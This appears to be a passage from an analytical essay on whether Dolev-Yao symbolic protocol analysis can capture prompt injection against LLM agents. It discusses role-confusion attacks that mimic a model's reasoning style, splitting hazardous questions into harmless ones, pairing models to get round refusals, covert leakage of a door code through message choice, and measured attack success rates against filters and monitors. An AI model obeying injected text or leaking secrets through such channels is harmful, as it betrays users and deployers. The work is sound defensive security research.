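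An attacker who writes an email can write anything, so a list of the attacker's possible messages excludes nothing. Proofs in the Dolev-Yao model depend on exclusions, such as the fact that an attacker who holds only E_B(M) can't produce M. The size of the list isn't the main problem, since the closure in the Dolev-Yao model is also infinite.

To get a useful list, an analyst would have to group texts by what they make the model do. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) describes several differently worded requests that all lead an agent to fetch the same customer record. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack.

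*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) reports a test of such a filter, SENTINEL, which examines the wording of notes that an attacker has forged for an agent to read. An automated attacker rewrote its notes after learning whether SENTINEL had caught them or they had failed to convince the agent. On every model, the attacker succeeded as often as with no defence, and it needed only its first batch of eight notes to get through.

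Grouping texts by meaning doesn't work either, because texts with the same meaning can have very different effects. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied attacks that imitate the style in which a model writes its own reasoning. When they reworded the forged reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. When they kept the style but made the argument absurd, the success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for plausible arguments.

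The same text can also have different effects. If an email ends with "please forward this to the whole team", a program that summarises emails might mention the request, while an agent with an email tool might forward the email. An equation between messages, such as x ⊕ y ⊕ y = x, has to hold wherever the messages occur, but two sentences that have the same effect on one model after one conversation may not have the same effect anywhere else.

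### Replies without a specification

The protocol fixes each honest user's reply with a rule, such as B's E_X D_Y, that covers infinitely many messages. Dolev and Yao could therefore add these replies to the attacker's operations.

A language model can have such a rule. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* points out that if a model has fixed parameters and always picks the most probable next token, it is formally a finite rewriting system. Each rule replaces a context with the same context plus one more token. The model's replies are therefore fixed in this case, although nobody wrote them down.

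However, these rules are of little use to an analyst because each covers only one context. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts of 1,000 tokens, each with its own rule, and the only compact description of all these rules is the network itself. To check a property like balance, an analyst would need a statement that holds for every context. Even modest statements of this kind are hard to prove, as the certificates for image classifiers show.

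The rules also change. Most services choose tokens partly at random, and developers regularly replace their models. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, tested commercial models for 41 patterns of risky behaviour and describes the results as a snapshot of three weeks in August and September 2025. A protocol's specification changes too, but analysts can read the new version. Two services built on the same version of a model can also respond differently because their developers gave it different instructions. Dolev and Yao, by contrast, assumed that every pair of users follows the same format.

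Memory makes the problem harder still. In the protocols that Even and Goldreich studied, a user applies a predetermined operator to the last message received and remembers nothing else. They then let operators change one half of a message and leave the other half alone. They first described this as a slight relaxation of the rule against memory, but it made the security question undecidable. A language model's reply can depend on everything in its context, and Schwarz found that instructions could stay in a conversation and take effect several turns later, after a harmless message.

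Analysis can still succeed when the problem is undecidable, as Tamarin's results show, but Tamarin starts from a written rule for each honest participant. For a language model, the analyst has to invent that rule, or let the attacker choose it, as Dongol does with the parser and the oracle.

### Data that can act as instructions

In Example 1, the secret M could be a poem or a list of commands, and B would treat it the same way. Dolev and Yao didn't need to state that messages can't rewrite the protocol, because B's program and B's messages are separate.

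Cryptographic protocols do have a milder confusion, called a type flaw, in which a user mistakes one kind of data for another. Suppose B should receive a message containing a new key, but the attacker replaces it with an old message that has a nonce of the same length in the key's place. If B mistakes the nonce for the key, anyone who knows the nonce can read what B encrypts next. Heather, Lowe and Schneider (2003), in *How to prevent type flaw attacks on security protocols*, proved that tagging each field with its intended type is enough to prevent these attacks. B would then find the tag "nonce" where "key" should be, and stop.

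Databases had a more serious version of the problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C explains that parameterised queries fixed this by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database can't run the text as a command, whatever it contains.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it has fetched as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. If a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the reader to approve it, nothing in the model's design marks that sentence as data rather than an instruction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

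Developers do put tags in the sequence to show whether a passage comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye and colleagues tested whether models rely on these tags. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity which tag surrounds a passage. The training texts were identical except for the tags, so the probes could learn nothing else. They then applied a probe to a conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning. The figures give the average probability that the probe assigned to "this is the model's reasoning" for that part of the conversation:

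| Tags on the conversation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Everything tagged as coming from the user | 85% |

The tags made almost no difference. The model internally represented text that sounded like reasoning as reasoning, even when the tag marked it as someone else's words. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes found the least confusion of this kind and 70% of the time where they found the most. This is a correlation, but the experiment with rewritten text suggests that style is at least part of the cause.

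A tag inside a protocol message works because B's program compares the tag with the expected type and stops if they differ. A model has no such check, so training may make a tag affect its output, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers. In ASIDE, the surrounding software labels which tokens are data, and the model pairs up their numbers and changes each pair (a, b) to (−b, a). The word "delete" is therefore represented by different numbers as data than as an instruction. Unlike style, this mark is beyond the attacker's control.

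ASIDE made several small models noticeably better at separating instructions from data, with little loss of usefulness. Averaged across the models, attack success fell on all four sets of injections hidden in data, from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better. Zverev and colleagues did not train the models against attacks, so the design itself seems to help. But the design only marks which tokens are data for the network's later layers, and those layers can still produce a response that follows an instruction in the data.

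### Learning part of a secret

Under the closure rules, a secret is a single term that the attacker can either derive or not. This is reasonable for a random 128-bit key. Even if the attacker learned the answers to 14 yes-or-no questions about it, roughly 2¹¹⁴ possibilities would remain, far too many to try.

A four-digit door code is different. It has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, since log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3. Suppose an assistant knows the code and refuses to reveal it, but truthfully answers questions such as "is it above 4999?". Each well-chosen question halves the number of possible codes. As 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384, 13 answers may not be enough, but 14 always are. If the door allows three tries, the attacker can get in even sooner:

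| Answers received | Most codes that can remain | Chance of opening the door in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 7 | 79 | at least 3.8% |
| 10 | 10 | at least 30% |
| 12 | 3 | 100% |
| 14 | 1 | 100% |

In the symbolic model, the attacker learns nothing from this conversation. It could already write "yes" and "no", so receiving them adds no new term to its closure, and no rule builds the code from a series of answers. An analyst could add a rule that turns these 14 answers into the code. But the attacker might instead ask whether the code is odd, or whether its digits add up to more than 18. The analyst would need a rule for every set of questions whose answers determine the code.

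Dolev and Yao's definition of security assumes that M is arbitrary, and they warned that a protocol falls outside the simple version of their model if someone knows the structure of M and can check a guess against it. Passwords are the usual example. Baudet explained in a talk on guessing attacks that a protocol has to hide even partial information about a password, such as a checksum, because an attacker can use it to confirm a guess. The type tags that Heather and colleagues recommend can also confirm a guess. If a password encrypts a tagged message, the attacker can try passwords until the decrypted message contains the word "nonce".

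Symbolic analysts now have a stricter property for such cases, called static equivalence. Two sets of messages are statically equivalent if no test available to the attacker can tell them apart. In the door-code example, the property fails at the first answer, because "is it above 4999?" gets different replies for 1234 and 7777. This detects the leak, but the result is the same after one answer as after 14, even though the attacker is certain to know the code only after 14. An assistant that is supposed to answer some questions about private data would fail immediately, as it would under noninterference.

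*Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (Moran, 2026) proposes a more direct repair, which gives each secret a number between 0 and 1. It aims to cover side channels, such as the time a computer takes to decrypt a message, which can reveal a key gradually. The rules for building and opening messages stay the same, and the attacker knows a message only as well as the least-known part needed to derive it. Each new observation multiplies the secret's number by another number between 0 and 1, and the attack succeeds once the result crosses a threshold.

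Moran calls the number a degree of possession, but repeated multiplication makes it smaller, so it is easier to understand as the share of possibilities that remain. With this change, even Lowe's repaired version of the Needham-Schroeder protocol can fail. Encryption is still perfect in the model, and the failure comes from small leaks that would be harmless individually.

For the door code, each useful answer would multiply the number by 1/2, and after 14 answers it would be below 1/10,000, as it should be. But multiplying assumes that the observations are independent. If the attacker learns the first two digits, the number is multiplied by 1/100. If the attacker then learns the same two digits again, it falls to 1/10,000, as if only one code were left, when 100 remain. This happens because there is one number for the whole code and no record of which part the attacker knows. Someone also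 has to decide in advance how much each observation leaks, which is difficult if the attacker can ask anything in ordinary language.

### Harmless answers that add up

The secret may also be knowledge that a developer doesn't want a model to pass on, such as how to make a weapon. An attacker who can't get a direct answer may be able to work it out from answers the model does give. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call such an attacker an inferential adversary. An inferential adversary succeeds to the extent that it learns more, whereas what they call a security adversary either succeeds or fails at making the model produce a forbidden output.

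In their experiment, a small language model played the attacker and tried to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. It broke each question into less suspicious ones, put those to a larger model protected by filters, and combined the replies. Glukhov and colleagues measured the attacker's belief in the correct option before and after, and defined the leakage as

p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

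The factor in front gives more weight to leaks that leave the attacker nearly certain. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first is much more dangerous, and the formula gives it 100 times the weight.

The indirect attack leaked more than a standard jailbreak in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. It also triggered the filters less often. The models are from 2024, so the exact figures matter less than the method. Each reply can pass a filter even when the replies together reveal the answer.

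Under Glukhov and colleagues' definition, a defence against this would have to keep the expected leakage below a limit ε over any k questions, even for the attacker whose existing knowledge makes the answers most revealing. Prior knowledge matters in the door code example because, with logarithms to base 2, an answer that reduces 10,000 codes to 5,000 counts as only 0.0002 of leakage, but one that reduces two codes to one counts as 1. A limit that seems acceptable for a stranger could be far too loose for someone who already knows most of the code.

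Glukhov and colleagues give an example of such a defence, which sometimes returns an empty reply. If the most revealing reply would leak ten times the limit, the system gives a real reply only one time in ten, so honest users who ask the same kind of question get a tenth of the benefit. They prove that other defences with this guarantee also limit what honest users can learn, unless what those users want to know has little to do with the forbidden knowledge. The guarantee also requires a list of forbidden questions and answers. So instead of listing the attacker's possible messages, the defender has to list what the attacker must not find out, which is also difficult.

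An attacker can also divide the work between several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that often doesn't. The capable model did the difficult but harmless part of a task, and the weaker one turned the result into something harmful. In a test of writing deliberately insecure code, one pair succeeded 43% of the time, although neither model exceeded about 3% alone. Other pairs gained less, and one weak model went from 25% alone to 31% with help. Another language model graded the results, so the exact rates are less certain.

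The 1983 Dolev-Yao model suits this problem better than testing AI models one at a time. Its attacker may apply any user's replies in any order, so the analysis includes combinations in which every step is harmless alone. But a protocol has a known set of replies, while an attacker on AI systems gains another operation whenever any developer releases a new model. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing for harmful combinations after they release a model.

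### Rules about effects

Defenders of a symbolic approach can reply that analysts should list the agent's possible actions instead of the attacker's possible wordings. An email does harm when it makes an agent call a tool or send data, and an agent has a limited number of tools. McHugh distinguishes the attacker's goal, the wording that conveys it, and what the system then does, and suggests labeling attacks by the tool or effect instead of the wording. McHugh intends this for classifying attacks, but runtime monitors rely on the same idea. Zheng and Yang treat an action the model proposes as only data until ordinary software accepts it, and they don't let the model's explanation authorize it.

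Suppose a hotel's assistant reads emails from guests. It handles 200 bookings, each with a four-digit door code, and can do three things:

- look up a booking;
- cancel a booking;
- send one of five standard messages to the guest named in a booking.

This gives 200 + 200 + 1,000 = 1,400 possible actions. The request "cancel booking 17" is the same action whatever email led to it, so there is no need to group texts by effect. The model may still react unpredictably, but the monitor's response to each of the 1,400 requests is fixed and anyone can inspect it. At this level, an email can't add a fourth tool, the list is finite, and three of the Dolev-Yao assumptions hold again.

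The monitor still needs a rule for which actions to allow, since guest 17 may cancel booking 17 but a stranger may not. David C recommends that while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. The assistant could then cancel booking 17 in response to an email from guest 17, provided the hotel can verify who sent it.

Secrets can still leak through permitted actions. Suppose guest 17 has taken over the model with a prompt injection, and the model has the code for room 18 in its context. The model could convey the code through its choice among the five standard messages. Six messages allow 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences, enough to represent each of the 10,000 possible codes. Every message would be harmless and go to a permitted recipient.

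The hotel could prevent this by limiting guest 17 to one message, which would leave 2,000 possible codes, but that would inconvenience guests. A better remedy is to keep the codes out of the model's context and have ordinary software insert each code into the message for the right guest. The labels that Garby and colleagues use would also catch the leak.

Now suppose the hotel lets the assistant write its own messages so that it can answer questions about breakfast or parking. The list of recipients is still short, but the list of possible messages again includes every possible text. A monitor can stop the assistant from writing to strangers, but it can't tell from the recipient's address whether a message gives a guest false information. McHugh's scheme has a similar weakness because it needs a separate field for attacks that hide something harmful in the arguments of an otherwise permitted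 tool call. A chatbot without tools has no effect other than the text it produces, so switching from wording to effects doesn't help.

Rules about effects work best when a program can compare an action with something outside the text. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* describes a defence that checks a note against what happened and ignores its wording. No attack succeeded, and the upper confidence limit on the adaptive attacker's success rate was 1.3%. Like the signed records in *PCM*, this defence works only for claims about past events.

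*Symbolic Parallel Composition for Multi-language Protocol Verification* (2025) describes another approach from cryptography, a symbolic model that lists only what the attacker can't do and allows everything else. This suits AI agents better than the original Dolev-Yao list because nobody can list every email that might mislead the hotel's assistant, but the hotel can state that no email will make the assistant write to someone without a booking. In cryptography, such statements depend on problems that people believe to be hard, but for AI agents they depend on software that refuses the action, so they are only as reliable as that software and cover only what it can check.

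The table compares the four assumptions:

| Assumption | Why it is reasonable in cryptography | Status for learned models |
|---|---|---|
| There is only one way to build each message | The main exceptions, such as exclusive-or, follow short equations that analysts can add | Fails for wording, because no known equations show which texts have the same effect; holds for tool calls with a fixed set of arguments |
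| Honest users reply by fixed rules | The protocol specifies each reply, and one rule covers every message | A fixed model that makes no random choices has a definite reply to each context, but no short rule describes them all; a monitor's replies can follow such rules |
| A message can't change the rules | Programs are separate from messages, and type tags prevent confusion between fields | Fails inside the model, where marking data reduces successful attacks without eliminating them; a monitor can enforce it for tool calls |
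| The attacker either has a secret or doesn't | Keys are long and random, so a small leak leaves too many possibilities to try | Fails for short secrets and for knowledge that someone can infer from permitted answers; restricting tool calls doesn't restore it unless the secret stays out of the model's context or the software tracks where it goes |

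## Can yes-or-no derivation describe a probabilistic target?

In the symbolic model, the attacker either can or can't derive a message, and an attack that exists works every time. A language model that picks its words partly at random may ignore an injected instruction in one run and follow it in the next. An attack on it therefore has a probability of success, which depends on how many times the attacker can try.

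### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. To keep the attacker's chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 100,000.

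Guessing a cryptographic key also involves repeated attempts, but success is far less likely. At a billion guesses per second, making 2⁶⁰ guesses at a random 128-bit key would take more than 36 years, and the chance of finding it would be only 2⁶⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10²⁰. Dolev and Yao could therefore reasonably treat guessing a key as impossible.

Success rates against language models are far higher than that. In September 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 in its system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. The security company Gray Swan had tested several models on prompt injections that people wrote for public competitions, in 37 scenarios covering coding, other tools and control of a computer screen. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, though other companies' models may have had some. The table shows how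 often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The last column shows the rate expected if attempts were independent.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 almost exactly matches the figure that independence predicts, but this means little because only 5 of its 7,124 runs failed (about 0.07%, the rate used for the last column). The other two Claude models did better over 15 attempts than independence predicts.

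The gap was much wider in older tests with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that model in November 2025 of 4.7% for 1 attempt, 33.6% for 10 and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth. VentureBeat reports similar figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer screen. The success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200, or 57.1% for 200 with safeguards. Ten independent attempts would have been enough to pass 78.6%.

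### Why attempts are not independent

Some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose an injection works 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1%. If every scenario had that rate, 100 attempts at a random scenario would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Here the chance is 43%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

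Anthropic's coding tests show this clearly. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic also repeated the tests with a filter that looks for injected instructions in tool results. These are the results for models that could reason before acting:

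| Model | Filter | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, if independent | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | no | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | yes | 2.05% | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | no | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | yes | 0.39% | 22 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | no | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | yes | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

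If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had the same 9.26% chance of success, the probability of all 200 attempts on a given scenario failing would be about 4 in a billion. Yet all 200 failed in nine scenarios. The successes were concentrated in the others, so the average rate overstates the danger in some scenarios and understates it in the rest.

Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the exact task and every attempt increases the risk of detection. Still, Fable 5.1 failed about 0.07% of the time against a fixed collection of attacks and 9.26% of the time against Shade. The tasks differ, but the fixed attacks also did poorly in coding, succeeding 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% overall.

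Repeating the same text may also achieve nothing. A model that always picks the most probable next word gives the same reply to the same context, so an attempt that fails once will fail each time it is repeated in that context.

The dependence helps an attacker that can learn from failure. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tried fixed jailbreak templates, such as ciphers and role play, about 50,000 times on each model, and at most 0.2% of the attempts succeeded. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. A tester can therefore learn more from three adaptive attempts than from 50,000 fixed ones.

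Attempts on different victims can also succeed or fail together. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and hijack every agent that summarises it. Suppose an email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hijacking an agent. If the agents respond independently, each mailing to a thousand inboxes hijacks one agent on average. But if they all run the same model and respond alike, 999 mailings may fail and the next may hijack a thousand agents. The average is the same, but a thousand hijacks at once are much harder to deal with.

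A single average does not show how an attack's success rate varies between scenarios or with repeated attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average success rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's indirect prompt injection tests against GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean that attacks always succeed in about 1 scenario in 27 and never in the rest, or that they succeed occasionally in every scenario. In a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic was the only one of four large developers to publish success rates for different numbers of attempts.

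An analyst who still wants to use derivation rules can let the attacker choose among all the model's possible replies, attach a probability or a grade to each rule, or use a failure rate from tests as an input.

### Counting every possible reply

Dongol removed randomness by letting the attacker decide when the model obeys. An analyst can do the same for any model that samples its words. Unless the software excludes the least likely words, every text has some chance of appearing, so an analyst who counts every possible reply has to assume that the attacker can dictate the model's output.

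A system that passes this analysis is secure whatever the probabilities are, however many attempts the attacker makes, and whether or not the attempts are independent. This is a big advantage because the probabilities are hard to measure.

The drawback is that a system that fails may still be good enough. An agent that obeys an injected payment request half the time fails, and so does one that obeys it once in 10²⁰ attempts, because the payment is possible in both cases. Every encryption scheme fails by the same standard, since someone could guess the key. The Dolev-Yao model avoids this by treating a probability of 2⁻⁶⁸ as zero, which is harmless. The worst-case analysis of an agent instead treats a probability of 0.07% as one, which can force a designer to remove tools or block actions that would rarely have caused trouble. This helps to explain why CaMeL, with its policies on, completed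 only about 30% to 40% of tasks in the newer tests.

How much this matters depends on the damage an attack could do. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, accepts that training has made these attacks much harder but still advises against deploying a system if an attack could cause irreversible damage. Worst-case analysis seems right for such systems, even if it rejects some that would never have failed. It is harder to justify for an agent that might add a wrong calendar entry.

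### A rule for lucky guesses

Zunino and Degano (2005) also put probability into the Dolev-Yao model, in *Weakening the Perfect Encryption Assumption in Dolev-Yao Adversaries*. They kept the usual rules for pairing, splitting, encrypting and decrypting, and added a rule that lets an attacker who has an encrypted message try to guess its key. The guess succeeds with probability p(η, T), where η is the length of the key and T is the number of operations the attacker has already performed.

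Zunino's thesis, *Models for Cryptographic Protocol Analysis*, gives the details. Let S(t) be the attacker's best chance of learning a secret with t steps left:

- If the attacker already knows the secret, S(t) = 1.
- If it doesn't and no steps are left, S(0) = 0.
- If it can choose between several steps, S(t) is the value of the best one.
- The value of a guess is p × S(t − 1) after a correct guess, plus (1 − p) × S(t − 1) after a wrong one.

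This separates the attacker's choices from chance, and the analysis takes the maximum over the choices and the average over chance. The same calculation works for an agent. Suppose a leak needs two obeyed injections, one to read a file and one to send it. If the agent obeys each injection 20% of the time and the attacker has three attempts in total, the leak happens 10.4% of the time, while a yes-or-no analysis would show only that an attack exists.

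But the answer is sensitive to the assumption of independence. If an agent that has obeyed once obeys again 90% of the time, the chance of a leak rises from 10.4% to 34.2%.

Zunino and Degano's main result is that adding the guessing rule makes no difference to whether a protocol is secure, provided that p is negligible and the attacker's number of steps is polynomial in η. In simplified form, the argument is:

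1. If some attack needs no guessing, it works in both models, and the protocol is insecure in both.
2. Otherwise, every attack needs at least one correct guess. An attacker with t steps can make at most t guesses, so it succeeds with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^t, where p is its chance on the most promising guess. This is never more than pt.
3. A negligible function multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible, so the attacker's chance is negligible and the protocol is secure in both models.

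They proved the same for authentication. According to Zunino, Baudet reached a similar result for another probabilistic extension. *Weakening the Dolev-Yao model through probability* (2009) also attaches probabilities to the strength of cryptographic functions and proposes adding them to existing protocol checkers. It uses the Yahalom protocol as its example.

Yes-or-no derivation is a fair approximation when pt, the chance of success per attempt times the number of attempts, is small. For 2⁶⁰ guesses at a 128-bit key, pt is 2⁻⁶⁸, and the analyst can ignore guessing. For 100 attempts at an agent that obeys 1% of injections, pt is 1, so the bound is uninformative. The theorem also holds only as keys get longer, and a language model has no key length to increase. Zunino points out that the limit on the attacker's steps is essential, because with unlimited guesses the attacker's chance of learning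 a secret the protocol sends encrypted approaches 1.

The assumptions about p are harder to transfer. In Zunino and Degano's model, p may rise as the attacker does more work, but it doesn't depend on whether earlier guesses failed. That independence is reasonable for a long random key, because a wrong guess rules out one key and reveals almost nothing about the others. It fits AI4I's attacking model poorly, because that model used each refusal to write a better prompt. One extension in the thesis lets the attacker use more resources on a single guess to improve its chances, which is closer to a long search for the right wording.

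But someone still has to supply a value for p, and nobody knows how to calculate a safe one for a language model. The chance that a model obeys an email depends on the text, which the attacker writes, so a safe value would have to cover the most persuasive text anyone could write. Zunino and Degano assume that p is negligible because cryptographers have good reasons to think that strong encryption exists. There is no similar reason to assume a small p for a language model.

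### Grades instead of probabilities

Moran's fuzzy Dolev-Yao model, from April 2026, grades the attacker's knowledge from 0 to 1. An encrypted message, for example, gets the lower of the plain message's grade and the key's grade. Moran proves that if every grade is 0 or 1, the model's rules give exactly the ordinary Dolev-Yao derivations.

These grades are not probabilities, and Moran doesn't present them as such. An attack that needs ten independent pieces of luck, each with a probability of 0.1, succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts, but the minimum of ten grades of 0.1 is still 0.1. An analyst could use the model to rank attacks by how much knowledge they need, but not to estimate how often any of them would work.

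For the case studies, Moran used a modified version of Murphi, a program that visits every reachable state of a small system. In Lowe's repaired version of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, it checked 127,742 states without finding an authentication failure. Moran then added rules for side-channel leaks and left the honest users' steps unchanged. Murphi found a nine-step attack:

1. The attacker takes a rough side-channel reading and then a finer one. A number that measures its uncertainty falls to 37.95 and then to 4.96.
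2. A starts a run. The attacker intercepts the message and passes it on to B.
3. B replies with a nonce. The attacker intercepts the reply and forges the final message, which should prove that A has received the nonce.
4. B accepts the forgery and believes it has completed the run with A.

In a separate check, B's nonce also stopped being secret. Moran reports the same change from safe to unsafe in four shared-key protocols, but those models follow one template and fail through the same 15-step pattern, so they add little evidence.

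The attack depends heavily on numbers the modeller chose. Moran acknowledges that experts currently have to set the starting grades, the size of the leaks and the threshold at which partial knowledge becomes usable. Two readings are enough here because of those settings. Moran suggests that measurements from real hardware could eventually replace them. That seems feasible for the time a chip takes to decrypt a message, but harder for an AI system, which may leak more depending on how a question is phrased.

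Moran's definitions are also inconsistent. The formula counts a secret as lost when its grade rises to the threshold, but leaks can only lower the grade. The Murphi programs avoid this conflict by tracking uncertainty separately and allowing the forgery once the uncertainty is low enough, so the case studies don't quite test the rules as written.

### Using a measured rate

Instead of assuming a probability, a developer can measure one. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, show how measured rates could enter a proof. Suppose a defence tries to delete anything from a web page that names a forbidden action before the agent's model reads the page. A separate program then checks each action the model proposes. Define four probabilities:

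- q, that the deletion fails and the model sees the forbidden action;
- p_open, that the model proposes the action after seeing it;
- δ, an upper limit on the chance that the model proposes the action without having seen it;
- r, an upper limit on the chance that the checking program misses a forbidden proposal.

The probability that the agent carries out the forbidden action is then at most

r × (q × p_open + (1 − q) × δ).

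For example, if q = 5%, p_open = 40%, δ = 0.1% and r = 10%, the limit is about 0.21% per attempt. Over 100 independent attempts, this allows a 19% chance of success.

The formula also shows the difference between asking a model to follow a rule and enforcing that rule. A warning in the prompt deletes nothing, so q = 1 and the limit becomes r × p_open. The warning can help only by reducing p_open.

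The multiplication is correct only if r holds for the proposals that attackers produce. An attacker will look for texts that both persuade the model and get past the check, so an average over ordinary attacks could be much too low. For example, Anthropic's filter, which checks tool results before the model acts on them, cut Shade's success rate to 22% of its former level against Fable 5.1 and to 15% against Opus 5. A value measured on one model would have been wrong for the other. But on Fable 5.1, the number of scenarios that Shade broke within 200 attempts fell only from 31 to 18.

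Measuring a very low success rate also takes many attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate p is below about 3/n. The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a tester could only be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.3% of real attacks would succeed.

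Willison warns that 6,000 failed attempts guarantee nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. They also guarantee little against the same approach, because the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate would be 1 in 2,000 per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

To support a claim that attacks succeed no more than once in 100,000 attempts, a tester would need about 300,000 failed attacks in a row. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made just over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model was compromised at least once.

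Testing with more attempts doesn't make a measured success rate reliable if attackers later change their methods. The Decoder reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, the rate was 4.8%. Other test conditions had also changed, but any proof that used 2.0% as a limit would have been wrong within months. A stronger attacking model can make a bigger difference. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from a weaker model, but only 87% from a stronger one using the same number of queries.

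It may be more useful to start with an acceptable risk and calculate the success rate that a system would need to meet it. Suppose a bank wants an attacker to have less than a 1% chance of succeeding over 1,000 independent attempts. Then p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, must be about 1 in 100,000. Fable 5.1's rate against the fixed attacks was about 70 times that. The bank could still meet its target by blocking the attacker after 14 attempts, or by adding a check that misses at most 1 in 70 of the injections the model obeys. Against an attacker as successful as Shade was without the filter, even one attempt would be too many, and the check could miss only about 1 in 9,000. A check that reliable would need to work almost regardless of what the model does, which would bring the bank close to the worst-case analysis again.

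## Can a proof connect the symbolic model to a real system?

A symbolic proof covers an attacker who follows a list of rules, but real attackers can run any program. Cryptographers therefore looked for computational soundness theorems, which show that security proved in the symbolic model carries over to the computational model, where the attacker may run any efficient algorithm. They found such theorems for encryption and signatures, under certain conditions, and proved that equally general theorems are impossible for some other common operations. Proving a similar theorem for an AI agent would involve the same difficulties and some new ones.

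### Eavesdroppers

In 2000, Abadi and Rogaway, in *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography*, proved the first theorem of this kind, for an attacker who can listen to messages but can't send or change them. They used encryption with a shared key, so the same K encrypts and decrypts. To find the pattern of an expression, an analyst replaces every ciphertext that the eavesdropper can't open with a blank box. Two expressions are equivalent if they have the same pattern, apart from the names of the keys. For example:

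- pair(enc(K, yes), K′) and pair(enc(K, no), K′) both have the pattern pair(□, K′), so they are equivalent.
- pair(enc(K, yes), K) and pair(enc(K, no), K) give away K. The eavesdropper can open both ciphertexts, so the expressions are not equivalent.

Each expression E also has a computational meaning E, which is what a computer sends after it generates the keys and encrypts with a real scheme. Keys and encryption involve random choices, so E is a probability distribution over bit strings. Laud (2008), in *Computational soundness of formal encryption in the presence of key cycles*, states the theorem in one line:

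if E₁ ≅ E₂, then E₁ ≈ E₂, provided that neither expression contains an encryption cycle.

Here ≅ means the expressions are equivalent, and ≈ means no efficient algorithm can tell the two distributions apart with more than a negligible advantage. A program can compare two patterns almost instantly, and the conclusion holds against every efficient eavesdropper.

As with public-key encryption, the scheme has to add fresh randomness each time it encrypts. Otherwise anyone could tell pair(enc(K, yes), enc(K, yes)) from pair(enc(K, yes), enc(K, no)), although both have the pattern pair(□, □), and the theorem would be false.

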